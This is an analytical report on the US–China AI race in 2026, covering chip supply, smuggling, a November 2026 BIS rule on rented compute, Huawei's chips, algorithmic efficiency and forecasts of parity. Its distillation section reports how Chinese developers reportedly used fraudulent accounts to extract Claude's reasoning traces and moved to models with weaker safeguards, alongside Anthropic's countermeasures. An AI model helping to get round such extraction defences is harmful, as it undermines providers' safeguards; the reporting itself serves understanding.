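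The H200 would be a clear improvement over the H20, which is far slower. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The January 2026 policy made sales possible by changing how BIS reviews applications, but that change is not evidence of how many chips BIS has licensed or how many have arrived. Estimates of China's 2026 supply are therefore less certain than those for earlier years.

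#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is close to what Epoch could document from indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025) gave an even wider range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone.

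China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently and the statistics do not show which chips the servers contained.

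#### Rented data centres abroad

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is the hardest to estimate, because the chips never enter China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. Chinese companies can have rented only part of that capacity, which is shared among all customers.

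Rented capacity is one of the main parts of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a total of about two million. Rented chips may explain some of the difference, but both totals are too uncertain for subtraction to give the rented amount.

Both totals are also small compared with current American production. Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about as much computing power as Epoch's figures imply all of China had at the end of 2025.

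#### Huawei and other domestic chips

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure on assumptions that are deliberately generous to Huawei. If Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, the computing power it produced would still fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's would grow much faster.

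Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built on Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Site size matters especially for pretraining, because the chips have to work together on a single job.

### What limits domestic chips

The first limit on China's computing power is chip manufacturing. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced equipment and still uses a 7-nanometre process, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A newer process would fit more circuits onto each chip, and the chips would use less electricity for the same work. Huawei can make up for weaker chips only by using more of them.

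Analysts disagree about how many of Huawei's Ascend chips SMIC can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into individual chips, or dies. Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month in the firm's baseline scenario, so the supply of processor dies should not be the main obstacle. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that production still depends on dies that Huawei stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before the controls tightened. If so, output could fall when the stockpile runs out.

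A processor die is of little use for large models without high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. As a model generates text, the processor must keep fetching parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. Epoch considers memory the current limit on how many AI chips Huawei can complete. Its estimate for 2026 already accounts for domestic memory, foreign stockpiles, smuggled parts and slower substitutes.

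Large models have to be divided among several cards, so the interconnect, the links between cards, also matters. At one byte per parameter, the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen4-Max fill 2,400 gigabytes. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 17 cards. Nvidia's Rubin has twice the memory and needs nine. Neither count includes memory for the text the model is working on. Using more cards increases the traffic between them and, in a long training run, adds more parts that can fail.

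In Tom's Hardware's comparison of the two chips, the differences vary greatly by measure. A PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations per second.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 4-bit numbers | 2 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS for dense workloads, 50 for inference | 17.5 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory speed | 4 TB per second | 19.2 to 22 TB per second | About 5 times |
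| Link to other chips | 2 TB per second | 2.6 TB per second | 1.3 times |

The last figure for Rubin in Tom's Hardware looks too low and may be an error for 3.6, which would make Rubin's advantage 1.8 times. The gap is widest in arithmetic speed, which matters most for pretraining. With 8-bit numbers, which are common in training, the 950DT reaches 1 PFLOPS, about half the rate of the H100 from 2022. The gap is smaller when a chip runs a finished model, because memory speed matters more. That helps explain how DeepSeek could get about 42 per cent of a Blackwell card's output from a 950DT, although Blackwell is the generation before Rubin.

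Software is the remaining limit. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which engineers have refined for many years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. DeepSeek has been converting its software libraries from CUDA to CANN, and each conversion it publishes saves other Chinese developers some work. Training is harder to move than serving, since a fault in one chip or routine can stop the whole run or corrupt its results without being noticed.

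DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips to serve V4.1-Flash does not show that a developer can train a flagship model on them. A claim that a model was "trained on Ascend" may cover only post-training, or only a small model. To show that a flagship was trained entirely on Ascend, a developer's technical report would have to name the chips used at every stage, including pretraining. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that developers other than Moonshot and Alibaba train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware, and that it is still uncertain whether Huawei systems can run reliably for long periods. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed by VOA, said the real benchmark would be the performance of models trained fully on domestic chips.

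### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to close the rental route, which took effect four days later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

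Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is included. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, and an operator that later begins renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

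BIS anticipated several ways around the rule. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster among several buildings if the sites are networked to work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a company from a third country cannot rent the chips and train a model for a Chinese developer. Suppliers must also obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator does not provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

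Separate provisions require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them, but exempt companies headquartered in the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. This could hurt domestic alternatives to Nvidia just as the rental limits make them more necessary.

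Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a briefing by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, stresses that a pending application on that date is not enough. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could refuse nearly all of them or let much of the business continue.

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products a user sees. ByteDance could presumably rent chips for TikTok's recommendations under this exemption, after a filing with BIS, but not to train the models behind Doubao.

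The new policy's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the policy departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS also claims that its older rules already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past deals contestable. Even so, a data centre that depends on Nvidia for its next chips has good reason to comply before any court rules.

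### What the threshold allows

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold, close to the 750 that The Business Times reports. Fewer of the newer chips would be needed, about 86 Rubins based on the 4-bit speed in the table.

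In practice chips don't run at full speed all the time, because they wait for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s running for 90 days perform

750 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is roughly half of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking and less than 1 per cent of its estimate for Grok 4. A developer could finish a run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's in about five and a half months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 53 years, or about 160,000 H100s to finish within the 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times at best.

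So a developer cannot rent enough computing power for a frontier-scale pretraining run without a licence, but it can rent enough for research. In the same 90 days, 750 H100s could complete about 55 experiments, each a hundredth of the size of the Kimi K2 Thinking run. A developer might try to rent this much from each of several unconnected data centres. Whether it can depends on whether the 12 million applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, which AnJie Broad finds unclear in the text. If it applies to them together, the developer's competitors might already have used up the allowance.

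### Who is most exposed

Moonshot has the most to lose because it rents its computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas access. The person said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. The same person considers a mid-2027 release possible for Kimi K4, which would have been due in January 2027 at the usual interval.

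This estimate comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete cut-off, which BIS has not yet imposed. Moonshot's behaviour makes the estimate more credible. The company is trying harder to rent computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times. It has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries in the rule, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. Data centres in the region now have spare computing power, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware, which is consistent with losing Chinese customers.

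Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, in Triolo's view, but it has its own cloud business and chip designs to fall back on. DeepSeek and Z.ai are less exposed because both have worked with Huawei to build systems around Ascend chips. The rule could nonetheless further delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. That model was already behind schedule, partly because of American safeguards against distillation, so its delay is poor evidence of the computing rule's own effect.

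### Whether controls slow China or speed up its chip industry

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the one input China cannot quickly produce for itself. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that without any exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The range depends on how one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The institute also calculated that approving sales of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip, would cut the American advantage from 31 times to less than 4 times. In its most extreme export scenario, China would get slightly more computing power than the United States.

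These ratios describe new chips under an export ban that nobody evades. The American advantage in existing chips is much smaller. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, according to a White House report cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), and ChinaTalk estimates China's share at about an eighth. Dividing the two gives a ratio of roughly six to one, which is only a rough guide because the figures come from different methods.

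Critics of the controls can point out that after four years, Chinese developers were still only months behind, and that some of their progress came from learning to do more with fewer chips. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had found ways to cut the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model compares each piece of text with the others, by about a factor of ten. He attributed this to their shortage of computing power. But American developers can copy a published method and run it on far more chips, which limits China's advantage.

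The record is also a poor test of strict controls, because Chinese companies could get around the ones in place. By Epoch's median estimate, a third of China's computing power was smuggled, and developers could rent more abroad. The record shows that Chinese companies could keep up by using a mixture of legal, smuggled and rented chips, but not how they would do without the smuggled and rented ones.

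A second argument against the controls is that Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's, and the revenue will help Huawei improve. These sales would increase production soon only if Huawei were held back by a lack of customers, but Epoch's work suggests that the constraint is a shortage of memory. The Institute for Progress argues that even Huawei's peak output would fall well below Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing domestic ones. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Huawei through purchasing rules, whatever Washington does. On the evidence for 2026, the institute's argument is stronger. It would weaken if Chinese manufacturers solved the memory shortage, because Huawei could then make more chips to meet extra orders.

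The controls probably speed up the move to domestic software, where memory supply is not the obstacle. Converting a training system to Ascend takes skilled engineers months of work, and few companies would pay for it while they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Chan expects developers that have already made the change to have a head start. He thinks the performance gap with leading American models will widen in the near term, but that the shift could later make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo thinks 2027 will be the critical year for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

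## Distillation, efficiency and the advantage of following

A follower can stay close with less computing power because it does not have to repeat all of the leader's work. It can use published methods, and it knows that the result is possible. It can also train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Chinese developers have done all of this and added advances of their own. How much they owe to distillation is the most disputed question, and American measures against it in 2026 provide a first, partial test.

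### Why the second model costs less than the first

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. If the gain is threefold a year, a training run that needs 900 chips today will need 300 in a year and 100 in two years. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

Many estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency are close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Epoch AI's finding that the required computation halves about every eight months (2.8-fold a year), a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach's figure is based on the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them, so the agreement is less significant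 than it looks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate for catch-up progress, its term for reductions in the training computation needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Allowing for other evidence, the author expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

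Progress at the frontier is a different quantity, the amount by which better methods would raise the best model's ability if computing power stayed the same. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require training old designs at sizes nobody tried at the time.

A follower has help that the leader lacked. Once a model reaches some level, it can write good training data for smaller models, and its release encourages others to try for the same result. The first model to reach a level also often uses more computation than necessary. In the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score about a week later with far less estimated computation. Training efficiency did not improve that much in a week. The standard estimate of threefold yearly progress is also lower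 than the paper's 60-fold figure partly because it covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023.

These rates can be turned into a lag:

lag in years = log(leader's computation ÷ follower's computation) ÷ log(yearly gain)

Epoch's estimates, one of them speculative, imply that GPT-5 took about 15 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a run of Kimi's size would need about 30 months to reach GPT-5's level. At 20-fold a year it would need 11 months, and at 60-fold, eight. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after eight months. Its training may have taken more computation than K2 Thinking's, so this does not prove the 60-fold rate, but threefold looks far too low for a follower.

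MIRI's exact figures deserve less trust. A critic commenting on the post pointed out that single lines give anything from 1.2-fold to 19,000-fold a year. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another model that the critic thought wasteful, and got 16-fold and 44-fold. Newer models have also had more training aimed at the benchmarks, which exaggerates the gain. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and made a forecast that implies about 13-fold.

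Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that overall efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times, and attributes much of the gain to better data. It also describes experiments in which new methods helped large training runs more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger, though both runs were tiny by current standards. If the pattern holds at full size, the developer with the most chips gains the most from a published method.

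### What Chinese developers worked out themselves

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best documented Chinese design. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

In ordinary attention, a model stores a record of every earlier token and uses the whole record to process each new one, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the record with a fixed-size table, which the model updates with each token. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the size as 128 by 128 numbers. A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a long text, so K3 also has layers that can access all the earlier tokens.

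In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. K3's Attention Residuals instead let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains.

In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI claims that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those of Kimi K2, measured by how much a model improves for a given amount of computation. It attributes the gain to refined training and data recipes as well as the architecture. K2 came out a year before K3, so the claimed gain is about 2.5-fold a year, well below the rates for developers that are catching up.

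Outsiders have confirmed Kimi K3's design but not the reported gain. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the files Moonshot released to show that 69 layers use the new attention and 24 can attend to the full text. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, finds that most of the new components are more efficient versions of existing ones. Checking the figure of 2.5 would require training models of several sizes with both the old and the new methods, and a proper check would also need Moonshot's training data.

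K3's size may matter more than its new components. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that, allowing for inflated benchmark scores, K3 performs about as well as one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He doubts that Moonshot can soon make another such jump in size.

Z.ai took the opposite approach with GLM-5.4 and kept the model small. The model reuses some of its layers, which adds computation without adding parameters to store. This should suit a developer whose chips are short of memory. Researchers had tried the idea by 2018. According to Z.ai, models trained this way from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same computation, so it adapted an already trained model instead. *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* reports that when Z.ai tested the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, the model improved markedly and training cost rose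 by about 10 per cent.

That test does not show that GLM-5.4 matches models roughly three to four times its size. Z.ai ran the test itself, on a model 25 times smaller, and outsiders cannot yet download GLM-5.4. Parameter count also does not measure how much time or how many tokens a model uses on a task. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports an early independent result in which GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes on the KingBench 4 benchmark, against 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. Z.ai acknowledges that the model tends to reason for too long.

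### How a developer trains on another company's model

Distillation is an ordinary technique that American developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training computation. A company distilling its own model can copy the probability the model gave to every possible next token, whereas an outsider normally sees only the text.

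The simplest form of distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer collects prompts in the areas where its own model is weak, sends them to the stronger model and saves the replies. It throws out the bad ones and puts the rest into a common format. Then it trains its own model, the student, to give a higher probability to each successive token of the saved replies. Developers call this last step supervised fine-tuning.

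Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it replies, are more useful for distillation than final answers alone. A student model trained on traces can learn the steps for solving a hard problem, which it would otherwise have to work out for itself. American developers therefore hide the full traces or show only summaries, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several Chinese companies working to extract the traces from its Claude models.

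A stronger model can also act as a judge. The student attempts a task several times, the judge scores the attempts, and the developer trains the student to produce more of what scored well. The student learns from its own text, and only the scores come from outside. Anthropic says Z.ai had Claude grade outputs, filter training data, and write new tasks with solutions and tests.

### The accusations

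Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). In September, Anthropic published counts for five developers, which alone total about 190 million exchanges between March and July.

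| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 0.4 million |

The totals cover such different lengths of time that they cannot be used to rank the developers. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

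Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and says that Moonshot's customers thought the answers they received from Claude came from Kimi. If this is right, a test run through a developer's own service could measure the wrong model, although Anthropic does not claim that any benchmark was affected. A tester who runs the downloaded weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoids the problem.

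Only Anthropic can see the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses, but others have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and others early in the year, and in April the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the advisory covers GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

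Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The released files confirm that the architecture is new, but a developer can invent a better architecture and still train the model on Claude's outputs.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The number of exchanges cannot settle whether they are right. Even at an assumed 5,000 tokens each, the 190 million exchanges would total about a trillion tokens across five companies, while a single pretraining run may use 30 trillion. A trillion distilled tokens cannot replace pretraining, but post-training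 needs far less text and depends more on its quality. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks distillation is not the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models is small. His main example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 by extending the post-training. Z.ai attributes the improvement to more training environments, more varied tasks and more computation. Lambert argues that nobody can simply distil an environment or the systems that run thousands of them. He thinks the gap is also small because Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and because Z.ai concentrates on fewer uses. Chinese developers also buy training environments from some of the American companies that supply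 their rivals.

Anthropic's findings on Z.ai, published after Lambert wrote in August, weaken part of his argument, though not his other explanations. If Claude wrote tasks, solutions and tests for Z.ai, it helped build the material that Lambert considers hard to distil. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its training environments.

On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 finds that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain the timing, but so could better training in the visible, easily tested skills that the index rewards. scaling01 adds that the result could also reflect luck or the choice to look only at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Mowshowitz thinks K3 learned from Claude, but that this falls far short of fully explaining its capabilities. That seems the most reasonable reading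 of the evidence up to the summer. The companies' persistence in seeking Claude's outputs shows that they valued them, but not how much worse their models would have been without them.

### Countermeasures and the delay of GLM-5.5

According to a June 2026 article in Just Security, the American companies' technical defences had proved insufficient. Anthropic has since added several more. It traces groups of fraudulent accounts to the organisation behind them and bans the accounts together, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Smaller models called classifiers screen traffic for signs of extraction. Claude gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which newer models encrypt.

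By late November, the defences against distillation showed signs of working. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that they were part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, according to The Business Times. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. As data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta.

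The delay is not strong evidence that distillation is important, because several other things could explain it. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's current flagship, and a first training run at a new size often goes wrong. Z.ai may also have lacked enough chips. Safety work could have taken time, since the company is already holding back GLM-5.4's weights for safety reasons. The rule on overseas computing took effect only on 19 November, so it may prolong the delay but can hardly have started it.

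Moonshot's change of supplier is better evidence that distillation matters, because a company is unlikely to seek new sources of data that did little for its models. It also exposes a weakness in the defences, since a developer shut out by two companies can go to a third. Unless Google and Meta take similar measures, Moonshot loses only the difference in quality between their models and the best ones. Anthropic saw the same thing on a smaller scale when Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and moved to an older Claude model and one from another American company, whose safeguards it thought weaker.

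Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, so the safeguards have not stopped either company from improving its models. The limits on rented chips came within months of the stronger safeguards, so if the next flagships show Chinese progress slowing in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

### Whether a follower can pass the leader

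People often argue that distillation lets a developer approach the leader but never pass it, because a student model trained to imitate a teacher gets no examples of anything the teacher cannot do. The other benefits of following also shrink as the gap closes. At the frontier, nobody has shown that the next result is possible, and no better model exists to generate training data. A developer that had been gaining 20-fold a year by catching up would then be limited to the slower gains available to everyone.

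The argument that a student model cannot surpass its teacher holds for a student that copies everything one teacher produces, but developers have other methods. If a teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, the developer can keep only the correct solutions, and the student may learn to solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers. When the stronger model only judges answers, its ability limits the student even less, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. These methods could take a follower somewhat past its teachers in particular skills, but they help less with problems that no teacher solves and no judge can assess.

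Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the main exception. The developer gives the model a problem whose solution a computer can verify, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The reward comes from the check, so no teacher's ability limits the result. According to codepointer, Moonshot trained K3 on agentic tasks in 51 million sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers).

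K3's results suggest that this can bring a follower level with the leader in a narrow field. On KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes fast low-level programs for AI chips, scaling01 places K3 at the frontier with Claude Fable 5, released only 37 days earlier. A computer can check such a program by running and timing it. Computers can also check many mathematical answers, but K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, so a reliable check is not enough. The model must also be able to solve some of the problems already, because otherwise there are no successes to reward.

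Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, because the model has to run through every attempt, including the failures. A developer with ten times the chips can make ten times as many attempts, or give its model harder problems that need more attempts. Chinese developers can use reinforcement learning to pass the leader without copying anyone, but it is also where their shortage of chips hurts them most.

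## Forecasts of parity or a Chinese lead

If mid-2026 trends continued, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index and never on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most people who have put a date or a probability on Chinese progress were predicting less than parity, usually that a Chinese model would match an American one that had already been released. Parity would probably require a break in the trend, and a long American pause is the break that would require the least from China.

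### Extending the trend lines

scaling01 made both projections in July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100, so scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves that flatten towards the top. The curve through the best Chinese models starts lower, climbs faster and crosses the American one in late 2027. Moonshot's own curve is steeper still and passes Anthropic's in February 2027. The date therefore moves by most of a year depending on whether one follows a country's best models or those of its fastest company.

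A ceiling on scores can make the leader seem to slow down, because the last points are the hardest to gain. scaling01 tested for this by rescaling the scores to undo the compression near the top, and Moonshot and Z.ai still showed faster peak progress than the American developers. But Chinese developers have come no closer to catching up since July. The gap on the index was the same in October as in August, and it was far wider in November, after the method changed.

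The ECI has no ceiling, and there scaling01 fitted straight lines. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic was gaining 18.1, or 25 if one counts Claude Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier as a whole has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a lag of six months is a gap of 7 points. The time a follower needs to close it is

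time to close = gap ÷ (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

Dividing the 7-point gap between Z.ai and OpenAI by the difference in their yearly gains (16.2 − 14.3 points) gives about 3.7 years, which would mean parity in early 2030. On the same trends, Z.ai never catches Anthropic, because the gap grows by 1.9 points a year at the lower of Anthropic's two slopes and by 8.8 at the higher. Moonshot falls behind even OpenAI, the slowest-improving of the American companies, by another half a point each year. Since the frontier is the best model anywhere, a Chinese developer has to catch the fastest-improving American company to reach it.

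The formula divides by a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so small errors in either one can change the answer a lot. If Z.ai were gaining two points a year more than estimated, it would catch OpenAI in less than two years, and if it were gaining two points less, it would never catch up. Errors of that size are quite possible, since a single model changes Anthropic's slope by 7 points. The ECI lines show no sign that the gap with the frontier is closing, but they don't rule out that it is closing slowly.

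### Named forecasts

Shen's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?* describes the most specific forecasts, which came from an exchange on X in June 2026. Elon Musk, responding to a post about when China might produce a rival to Claude Fable 5, said "probably" the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", which Shen takes to mean before the end of 2026.

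Tang's forecast had not come true by early December, and Z.ai's release schedule makes it unlikely that it will. GLM-5.5, the obvious candidate to fulfill it, was due in August, according to The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its release then slipped to November, and one source expects it in the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The forecast was plausible. Trend lines by scaling01 had Moonshot reaching the estimated level of Mythos Preview, slightly above Fable 5, on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December. The lines could not account for delays to the models expected to reach that level. Z.ai could still meet Musk's date, but only if GLM-5.5 is released at the early end of its new range of dates and is as good as Tang hoped.

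David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, has made two claims that seem to conflict. He said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Weeks later, he said GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

The word "available" may explain the difference. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that a US export directive in June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all its users until 1 July. Sacks compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were not the best models in existence. His earlier estimate fits CAISI's results better, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a model six months older.

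Kyle Chan's forecast that the gap will widen in the near term is the newest of these, and the evidence from the autumn mostly supports it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation hold, but does not explain how it arrived at that number. Paul Triolo describes 2027 as the critical year because he expects the question about domestic chips to be answered then, but he does not predict the answer. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and global problems, says that a Chinese model as good as Mythos is likely within months. This is compatible with Chan's forecast, because a Chinese developer could match Mythos Preview in the spring of 2027 and still be further behind the frontier than it was a year before.

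### Probabilities

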